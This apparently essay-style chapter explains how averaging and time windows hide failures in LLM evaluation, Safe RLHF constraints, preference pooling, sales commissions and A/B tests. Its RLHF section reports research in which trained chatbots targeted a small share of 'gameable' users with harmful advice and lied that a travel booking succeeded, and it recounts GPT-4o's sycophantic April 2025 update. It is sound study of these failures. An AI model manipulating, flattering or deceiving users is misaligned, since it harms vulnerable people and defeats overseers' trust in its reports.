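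Unequal accuracy across runs has the opposite effect on the formula. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of its runs and 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 100 steps 57% of the time instead of the 37% the formula gives. Jensen's inequality applies here too, because p¹⁰⁰ is convex. Even an exact average step score therefore can't determine how often a model finishes the task.

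Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps reasoning models could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. If errors were independent, their accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and 99.81%. A test of single steps would need thousands of questions to detect that difference. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

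### Sudden jumps in ability

Compounding also featured in an earlier dispute over "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that these jumps came from the researcher's choice of metric. Scoring whole answers can make steady improvement per token look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%.

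*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports this account. Across 19 models tested on Korean reasoning problems, scores were near zero below a certain amount of training compute and rose sharply above it. The last step in one set of problems was simple division, which suggests that the weaker models failed because errors had accumulated in earlier steps.

Other researchers found jumps that a change of metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports sudden improvement on multiple-choice tests once a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was the probability of the correct choice. Picking one option doesn't require a long run of correct tokens, so this is strong evidence that compounding doesn't fully explain the jumps.

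*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to add numbers fell into separate clusters depending on their random starting point, even under a continuous metric. But that metric was the loss on the worst token in each answer, so although it had no pass/fail threshold, one bad token could still determine the score. The choice of metric seems to explain some jumps in measured capability, but not all.

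### Scoring for consistency

A benchmark can require repeated success directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

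Compounding alone would produce much of this drop. A model with a 97% chance of success on each independent try would succeed on all four tries 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the results measure performance on easy questions with a known risk of failure, not on a random sample of easy questions.

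Kelly and colleagues contrast consistent success with pass@4, a common score that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of four tries succeeds. At 90% accuracy per try, pass@4 is 99.99%, while the chance that all four tries succeed is 66%. The two figures differ only in the aggregation rule, and the gap would widen with more tries even if the model stayed the same.

The right rule depends on how the answers are used. A programmer who can test four attempts and keep one that works needs only one success, while an automated payment system that acts on every answer needs all of them to be right. An attacker, like the programmer, needs only one success. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and its answers are independent, it has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 tries.

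## Safety and preference scores averaged over prompts and users

Aggregation rules also affect how developers train models to avoid harmful answers. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that tends to score the preferred reply higher. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly on average, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. This averages over both the prompts and the people who made the comparisons.

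### A limit on average harm

A single score can't easily cover both helpfulness and harm, because a thorough answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had raters judge the two separately. They trained a reward model, R(x, y), to score how helpful reply y is to prompt x, and a cost model, C(x, y), to score how harmful it is. A reply is harmful if its cost is positive and safe otherwise.

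Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise the average reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every reply. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible replies, so they limited the expected cost instead:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0.

During training, the algorithm subtracts λ times the average cost from the average reward. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

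Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out a flaw they call "safety compensation". Suppose a model's replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. But a very cautious answer to one user does not protect another who receives dangerous instructions. Training also does little to fix the second reply, because the penalty weight λ falls while the average is below zero, and training then concentrates on helpfulness.

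### Counting only the violations

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), which is zero for a safe reply and equal to the cost for an unsafe one. The two replies then score 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. Since max(C, 0) is never negative, its average can be zero only if every reply the model might give scores zero. The condition

E[max(C, 0)] = 0

is therefore equivalent to the limit on every reply that Dai and colleagues originally wanted. It rules out offsetting because a reply with a cost of −10 now counts the same as one with a cost of −1, so extra caution on one prompt earns nothing to spend on another.

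The new algorithm optimizes safe replies only for helpfulness and applies the harm penalty only to unsafe ones. The penalty's weight, λ, never falls, and in theory it can grow without limit, until the penalty outweighs any benefit of a violation. But Peng and colleagues cap λ and estimate violations from small batches, so the trained model can still give unsafe replies.

To test for safety compensation, they chose prompts on which the model Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer, while training with the rectified constraint reduced the number of unsafe replies. In their training logs, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe near the end under the average constraint, compared with only a few under the rectified one.

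They also compared the methods on separate test prompts, using the cost model to judge safety.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe replies | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | |
| Average constraint | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Rectified constraint | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | |
| Average constraint | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
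| Rectified constraint | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Alpaca results fit the theory well. The two average costs are close, but the rectified constraint lowers the share of unsafe replies from 9.4% to 3.9%. The Llama results are harder to interpret because the average cost also fell a lot, and Peng and colleagues used different learning rates for the two methods. GPT-4o judged replies to a mostly different set of prompts and rated far fewer of them safe. The rectified constraint still did better, with 72% of replies rated safe against 51% for Alpaca, and 69% against 46% for Llama.

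Safety compensation passes the granularity test because the remedy keeps the same cost model and changes only how the costs are combined. The remedy can't correct mistakes in the costs themselves. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. One reply said this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this harmless reply unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues blame on the model's sensitivity to keywords.

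### Is a limit on every reply too strict?

Pandit and colleagues argue against limiting each reply separately, because training would then depend on the worst violation and become "brittle". Their own method also uses a maximum, but takes the average first:

max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is the permitted average cost. If d is zero, the replies with costs of −10 and +5 incur no penalty, whereas Peng and colleagues' rule gives 2.5. Pandit and colleagues use a cost score between 0 and 1, which limits how much a safe reply can offset, but doesn't prevent offsetting. Eight replies that score 0 and one that scores 0.9 would still meet an average limit of 0.1.

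The worry about brittleness is partly justified when the cost model is noisy. Random errors in the costs tend to cancel in a plain average, as they do when researchers average a translation metric over many sentences. They don't cancel after rectification, because overestimating a safe reply's cost can create a violation, while underestimating it has no effect. A strict limit could therefore teach a model to avoid harmless answers like the one about the locksmith. However, Peng and colleagues' algorithm penalises the average size of the violations with a capped weight, so it depends less on the single worst reply than their formal constraint does.

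*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a model's average harm score on a limited sample may be below the limit by luck. The algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the average from prompts held out of training, and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit.

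This protects against sampling error, but safe replies can still offset unsafe ones. Suppose half of a model's replies have a cost score of −10 and the other half, which are unsafe, have a score of +5. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the 90% upper bound on the average is about −2.35, so the model passes. More test prompts would only bring the bound closer to the same average.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise between limiting the average harm score and limiting the score of every reply. They compare the distribution of the new model's harm scores with the original model's, median with median, worst 1% with worst 1%, and so on. Developers can then decide how much weight to give improvements at each level.

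In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, 97% of replies were safe when the constraint counted only the costliest replies, compared with 93% under the average constraint. The model with fewer unsafe replies had the higher average cost, so selecting by average cost would have favored the less safe one. Weighting all levels equally gave 92%, probably because that constraint adds up improvements wherever they occur, so making safe replies even safer still helps satisfy it. However, when only the costliest replies counted, the reward model preferred the resulting model's replies less often.

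Even a 97% safe rate would leave many unsafe replies in a large deployment. The average constraint is still a starting point for newer methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) builds on the same trade-off between reward and cost, but applies it while a model generates answers instead of during training.

### Pooling people's preferences

The reward model has its own aggregation problem because its training data usually omits who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this sort of missing information "hidden context". They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating another reply. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and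 a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters enormously to the users who need it. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, the chatbot can give three replies, and users always choose the reply that is worth more to them:

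| Reply | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grants | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The reply about Pell Grants has the highest average value but comes last in the Borda count. Only the 20% of users with low incomes prefer it to each alternative, and the comparisons don't record how strongly they prefer it.

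If the reply were worth 4 to low-income users instead of 20, every comparison would come out the same, but its average value would fall to 1.6 and it would be the worst choice. No rule that uses only the comparisons can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons. This part of the problem fails the granularity test because splitting the comparisons by income would show that a fifth of users put Pell Grants first, but developers would still need to find out how much the information is worth to them.

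Pooling works well when raters differ only by random noise that affects every reply alike, because the Borda ranking then generally matches the ranking by average value. Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When strong preferences leave a trace

People may choose more consistently when they care more, in which case comparisons do contain some information about strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a user who values two replies at u(a) and u(b), on a scale from 0 to 1, prefers a with probability

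1/(1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

A larger β means that choices follow the user's values more closely. With the values in the college example divided by 20 and β set to 4, the reply about Pell Grants beats essay tips in 51% of comparisons instead of 20%. High-income users barely care which reply they get and often choose the grant information, while low-income users almost always choose it.

This doesn't fully solve the problem because the curve flattens out. A user who already chooses a reply 99% of the time has almost no way to express a preference ten times as strong. Gölz and colleagues note that if the probabilities rose in a straight line with people's values, pooled votes could identify the reply with the highest average value.

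They measure the loss by dividing the best possible average value by the average value a method achieves, and call the worst case over all populations its distortion. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations, no method can achieve more than about 39% of the best possible average value.

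Ordinary RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when it has to keep the chatbot close to its original model. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, and its distortion is close to the theoretical minimum. These are worst-case results, though, and Nash learning doesn't always help a minority. If users always chose the reply they preferred, it would also pick essay tips in the college example, because a majority prefers them to each alternative.

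### Other rules for combining preferences

Borda counts also depend on which other replies are in the comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, so A wins. A developer then adds C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. But B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7 and it wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a related criticism, that the rule can favour bland replies that most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

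One remedy is to keep groups of raters separate and preserve their distinct preferences while training the reward model. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) proposes a method for doing this. The paper simulates three groups of 20 raters who want concise replies of 20 to 35 words, technical ones of 40 to 60, or detailed ones of 60 to 90. A 50-word compromise would be too long for the first group and too short for the last.

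Developers still have to combine the groups' scores if they want a single chatbot for everyone. They might choose the reply whose lowest score from any group is highest, so that no group does too badly. But comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so one group's scores would fit the data equally well if the same number were added to all of them. Suppose the first group scores two replies 3 and 1, and the second scores them 0 and 1. The second reply has the higher minimum. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores makes the first reply win, although nobody's preferences have changed.

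Reward scores have no natural zero, so some ways of combining them across groups are ambiguous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only an affine combination, essentially a weighted sum of the groups' scores, avoids this ambiguity. Taking the minimum works well for an office's daily error counts, because zero errors means the same thing every day, but reward scores lack that shared reference point.

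Developers have to choose the weights in a weighted sum. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making alignment proportional to the population. Choosing the raters is also a form of weighting, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the raters' demographics can change how a model behaves. It adds that some prompts have several acceptable replies, which makes it unclear what a pooled score measures.

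Raters can also disagree because developers gave them different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labeling which were which. The model estimated a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The harmful reply had a higher average score than the safe one on 32.1% of the prompts. Comparing the bottom 1% of each range instead reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Changing the aggregation rule did help here, because a reply that scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness has a wide range.

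### Harm to a small group of users

A chatbot that can tell users apart can raise its average score by treating each kind of user differently instead of compromising between them. This is useful when people want different styles of answer, but dangerous when some of them reward harmful advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations the users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The users' background descriptions implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

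Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It also did this when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible. Williams and colleagues simulated the users' ratings, which may exaggerate how readily real people reward bad advice.

An average over all users can easily hide this behaviour, because a model that gives harmful advice only to the gameable 2% of users has the same overall rate as one that gives every user harmful advice 2% of the time. Calculating the rate separately for each group would distinguish the two models, provided the test includes gameable users.

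The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The benchmark prompts lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour, so splitting up the scores wouldn't have revealed the problem.

A different average would not have fixed the training either, because the gameable users' ratings are misleading: these users approve of replies that harm them. Giving a minority's ratings more weight could help the low-income students in the college example, but here it would strengthen the incentive to exploit the minority. Paid raters are somewhat less exposed to this targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

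Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In one where a chatbot's attempts to book travel failed, filtering stopped it from lying that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. They recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators usually don't have these.

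## Sales commissions computed by the quarter

A salesperson can often choose the quarter in which a deal closes, whereas averaging oil prices by month doesn't affect the prices. Many companies pay commission at a rate that rises with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. Suppose a company pays 2% on the first million dollars sold in a quarter and 10% on anything above that.

| First quarter | Second quarter | Total sales | Commission |
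|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $40,000 |
| $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $120,000 |

A salesperson who holds back the first deal for three months triples their commission. The company sells no more, receives some of its money later and pays an extra $80,000. In the office example, the weekly mean didn't reflect the harm done during the spiked week, whereas here the commission rises although nothing the company wants has improved.

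Closing a deal early usually costs more, because the customer wants something in return. Suppose one $1 million deal will close this quarter, and another customer would sign for the same amount next quarter. The salesperson offers the second customer 30% off to sign now. Sales for the quarter are $1.7 million and the commission is $90,000, compared with a total of $40,000 if the deals had closed in separate quarters. The company loses $300,000 in revenue and pays $50,000 more in commission.

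### What moving deals cost a software company

Companies that sell large software systems to businesses commonly use such plans, and call the higher rates accelerators. Larkin, in *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, gives a disguised example from one leading vendor:

| Sales in the quarter | Commission rate |
|---|---|
| First $250,000 | 2% |
| Next $250,000 | 4% |
| Next $500,000 | 8% |
| Next $1 million | 12% |
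| Next $2 million | 15% |
| Next $2 million | 20% |
| Above $6 million | 24% |

Under this plan, four deals of $500,000 earn $60,000 if they close in four different quarters and $175,000 if they close in the same one. Salespeople at the vendor could also take 20% off any price without asking a manager.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how quarterly commissions affected prices. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average size of about $350,000 and an average discount of over 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much larger the discount was when the deal closed in the quarter that paid the salesperson most. Salespeople bunched their deals into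 high-commission quarters and accepted significantly lower prices on those deals. Discounts were highest at the beginning and end of a quarter. Larkin estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of revenue, and found that a deliberate policy of charging different customers different prices didn't explain it.

A salesperson at the vendor described such a choice to Larkin. A $1.2 million deal was certain to close in the first quarter of 2000, because the customer's budget didn't allow it sooner. A second deal, worth about $200,000, could close in the last quarter of 1999, when the salesperson had no other sales, or in the same quarter as the first deal. Closing it early would earn a 2% commission, or $4,000, and waiting would earn 12%, or $24,000.

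The salesperson closed the deal early, on the last day of the financial year, because the vendor also gave an award each year to the top 10% of salespeople by annual sales, and this one was close to the cut-off. Among salespeople who faced a similar choice but weren't near the cut-off, each extra $10,000 of commission from waiting reduced the chance of an early close by over 30 percentage points. Near the cut-off, the effect was less than half as large. The prize was mostly a gold star on a business card and a short trip, but Larkin estimates that salespeople valued it at around $30,000.

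A reader of Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the industry blamed managers instead. The reader said that executives chasing quarterly figures press for deals to close, and that a salesperson can't give a 30% discount without approval. Managers probably do contribute, since the average discount was above the 20% that salespeople could give on their own. But general pressure at the end of a quarter would affect every deal, while Larkin compared deals by how much their timing was worth to the individual salesperson.

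Managers often have quotas too. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, Benson (2013) used data from 244 firms to study sales managers close to their own quotas. These managers had an incentive to keep poor performers and lower their targets, and this incentive explained 13–15% of the decisions to do so.

The 6–8% loss from mispricing doesn't account for any extra sales the plan produced. At a 7% loss, the plan would break even on revenue if it raised sales volume by about 7.5%. Kwak suggests that accelerators may make people work hard enough to justify the loss. Larkin raises another possibility, that they attract overconfident salespeople, who work towards the top rates but seldom reach them.

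### Financial year-ends across industries

The same pattern shows up in whole industries. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), an early version of work published in 1998, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their financial year and less at the beginning than in the middle, on top of ordinary seasonal effects such as Christmas. In many industries prices also fall substantially towards the year-end, but not by enough to explain all of the rise in sales.

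A strong final quarter followed by a weak first quarter could mean that salespeople moved orders forward, or that they worked hard to meet their annual quotas and then rested. In Oyer's account, all salespeople can vary their effort over the year, but only some can influence when customers buy. Consistent with this, the size of the effect varied between industries with product type, distribution method and salesperson turnover.

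Steenburgh, a marketing researcher, points out that if one salesperson delays an order and a colleague brings one forward, the company's total may not change, so both shifts can be undetectable in company-level data. These changes are invisible in the same sense as the office's errors. Steenburgh found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder, and to a lesser extent led them to shift the timing of orders.

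That result doesn't contradict Larkin's. A lump-sum bonus adds a fixed amount at one target, whereas the software vendor's plan could multiply the commission on a deal by twelve, and its salespeople controlled both the price and the timing of deals. The amount of gaming seems to depend on how much salespeople gain by moving a deal from one period to another and how easily they can move it.

### Why a flat rate resists timing games

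Let s(x) be a salesperson's pay for selling x dollars' worth of goods in one period. In the opening example, s($0) + s($2 million) = $120,000 and 2s($1 million) = $40,000. The pay rule is convex, so by Jensen's inequality it favours uneven sales over even sales with the same total.

In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) model a salesperson who has a fixed total to sell and can freely choose when to sell it. The salesperson bunches sales together if pay is convex, so that each further sale earns more, and smooths them over time if pay is concave, so that each further sale earns less. A flat rate gives no reason to do either. They cite evidence that chief executives smooth their companies' earnings to avoid the heavy penalty for falling short of market expectations.

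Mathematically, bunching resembles gambling. A salesperson who sells nothing in half of the periods and two million in each of the others gets the same average pay as one who bets each period's million on a fair coin toss. Barron and colleagues prove that a flat rate maximises profit when the salesperson is risk-neutral and can't be made to pay the company back for bad results. They assume that the company must apply the same rule throughout.

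Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) had reached a similar conclusion for people who dislike risk in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. Holmström (2016) explains the model in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. In each short period, a salesperson makes either one sale or none, and more effort raises the chance of a sale. The salesperson sees all the results so far before choosing how hard to work next. The company can't observe effort, and it pays at the end.

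The salesperson's satisfaction with money m, after effort that costs the equivalent of c, is

1 − e^(−r(m − c)),

where r measures dislike of risk. This form is called constant absolute risk aversion. If the salesperson has already earned w, it becomes

1 − e^(−rw) × e^(−r(m − c)).

The new factor, e^(−rw), is the same whatever the salesperson does next, so past earnings don't affect which choice is best. Economists say that there are no wealth effects. Each period therefore presents the company with the same problem as the last one, and the best solution is the same bonus for every sale. Adding up the periods gives

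pay = β + α × total sales,

where β is a fixed salary and α is the commission rate. The dates of the sales drop out because the company wants the same effort in every period.

A continuous version replaces single sales with a total that drifts upwards at a rate set by effort and fluctuates randomly around it. Pay linear in the final total is again optimal, and the best rate is easy to derive. Let e be effort, c(e) its cost and σ² the variance of the final total. The combined benefit to both sides, after subtracting the cost of risk to the salesperson, is

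e − c(e) − ½rα²σ².

The salesperson works until the marginal cost of effort, c′(e), equals α. Maximising the combined benefit under this condition gives

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises. If rσ²c″ = 1, the salesperson keeps half of each extra dollar. The share falls if sales depend more on luck or if the salesperson dislikes risk more, because a high rate then exposes them to more risk.

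The result depends on the salesperson being able to adjust their effort along the way. In an earlier model by James Mirrlees, the person chooses effort only once, and the company can get as close as it likes to an ideal outcome by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe penalty if output is terrible. Holmström explains that such finely tuned rules work badly once people can watch their progress. Near the end of a month, a salesperson who is far from the monthly target or has already met it may save potential sales for the next month. With a flat commission rate, either would earn the same from one more sale.

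### Where the assumptions fail

People's attitude to risk usually changes as they get richer, so real pay plans have wealth effects. *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* (Hemmer, 2017), a preliminary draft, shows that when preferences are modeled differently, the optimal rule has a convex part as well as a linear one. Some acceleration may therefore be right even for a company that understands timing games.

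Gaming may also take effort. Barron and colleagues find that if it takes effort for people to gamble with their results, the best contract is slightly convex, but not enough to make gambling worthwhile. They prove this for gambling, but the same reasoning should apply to a salesperson who has to work to persuade a customer to sign on a different date.

Some companies do care when sales occur. Chen (2000), in *Sales-Force Incentives and Inventory Management*, notes that pay affects the pattern of sales and that smooth demand makes production and stock easier to manage. A flat commission rate removes the reason to bunch sales together but doesn't reward a steady flow. When stock is limited, a target can even be the better choice. Dai and Jerath (2016), in *Impact of Inventory on Quota-Bonus Contracts with Rent Sharing*, describe a model in which the optimal contract pays a bonus for reaching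 a quota.

The basic model also has only one task, whose result the company can measure. Holmström's later work with Milgrom covers jobs in which some results are hard to measure. At the US bank Wells Fargo, tighter sales goals led some managers to open accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. This case fails the granularity test because the number of new accounts was the wrong measure, whatever the period or rate.

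### Changing the window or the rate

Shorter periods create more boundaries that salespeople can move sales across. Suppose the company in the opening example computes commissions monthly instead and pays 10% on sales above a third of a million. Steady sales of a million a quarter still earn $40,000 over six months. But a salesperson who books all of each quarter's sales in a single month earns about $147,000, without moving any sales from one quarter to another.

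Salespeople can easily move a deal by a month when most sales take one to two years to complete, as at Larkin's vendor. This is harder in a shop, where customers buy on the day they visit. Even so, in *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu found that the sales totals of small retail teams with daily targets clustered at the bonus threshold and at the points where the commission rate rose. Standard theory predicts that teams would avoid stopping just where the rate rises, so Kuhn and Yu attribute the clustering to motivation, with teams treating these points as goals. An attainable target also raised average daily sales, which is one reason to keep targets.

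Longer windows end less often, but Oyer's evidence concerns a window of a whole year. The researcher Harikesh Nair warns that quotas can lead people to hold back sales or effort once they have met the target or have no chance of meeting it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). A longer window can leave them in that position for months.

A rolling window has no fixed boundary. Each month, the company could calculate the quarterly commission on the last three months' sales and pay a third of it. The table compares this method with ordinary quarters for two deals worth $1 million each.

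| Gap between the deals | Fixed quarters | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| Same month | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| One month | $40,000 or $120,000 | $93,000 |
| Two months | $40,000 or $120,000 | $67,000 |
| Three months | $40,000 | $40,000 |

With fixed quarters, two deals closed a month apart earn three times as much if they fall in the same quarter as they do in different ones. The rolling window removes that jump and with it the reason to rush for a particular date, but closing both deals together still pays best. The window also makes it less clear whose work a commission rewards, because each deal affects three months' pay. Someone who takes over a colleague's customers may collect commission on the colleague's sales, or lose it, depending on how the company divides the total.

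A flat rate passes the granularity test for timing because it removes the reason to move deals between quarters. The company keeps the same sales figures and changes only how it turns them into pay. Salespeople still have some reason to discount. At a flat 5%, taking $100,000 off a price costs the salesperson $5,000 and the company $95,000, so a salesperson may still cut the price too far to be sure of winning a deal.

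A flat rate also makes strong incentives expensive. To pay 10% on every sale without raising anyone's total pay above the original plan's once they sell over $1 million, the company would have to charge each salesperson $80,000 a quarter. Someone who sold nothing would owe $80,000, which few people would accept. Accelerators pay a high rate on the last sale without that charge. Kwak suspects companies also keep them because experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay, and some would leave.

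## Ratings of single replies and their later effects

Online companies usually A/B test a product change for two weeks or less. They show the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compare the groups on a few measures. Users who dislike a change may take months to leave, so a short test can favour a version that drives them away. The same problem arises when developers train a chatbot on users' ratings of its latest reply.

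### A search bug that raised revenue

A bug in one of these tests gave some users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the search results. Bing judged its progress by revenue and its share of all searches, so the bug looked like a large improvement.

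To find a better target, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. A test splits users at random, which fixes the number in each group, so it can't show whether a change attracts more users. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine answers a question quickly, although a fall can also mean people are giving up. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often.

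In this invented example, a bug makes people search more in each session and visit less often.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bug | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| With it, first month | 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22,800 |
| With it, sixth month | 1,000 | 8 | 2.4 | 19,200 |

Total queries rise by 14% in the first month and fall below their original level only later, but sessions per user are already down in that first month. Bing's case therefore seems to pass the granularity test, because the company can count visits instead of searches using the same query log.

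Kohavi and colleagues don't report how sessions per user changed during the real bug. A later experiment, in which Bing deliberately made its results worse, provides better evidence. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often. Bing now weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter in a later book by Kohavi and co-authors.

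### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

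OpenAI has confirmed that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already used in training. Offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

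OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the sycophancy. It believed these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

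An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That diagnosis is plausible, but neither post describes the obvious check of training the same model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two.

Counting return visits seems to have been the right approach for Bing, but it may have made matters worse for ChatGPT. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, says that one version of the April update won its A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. The update can't explain every such problem, because some appeared before it. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, dates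 one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

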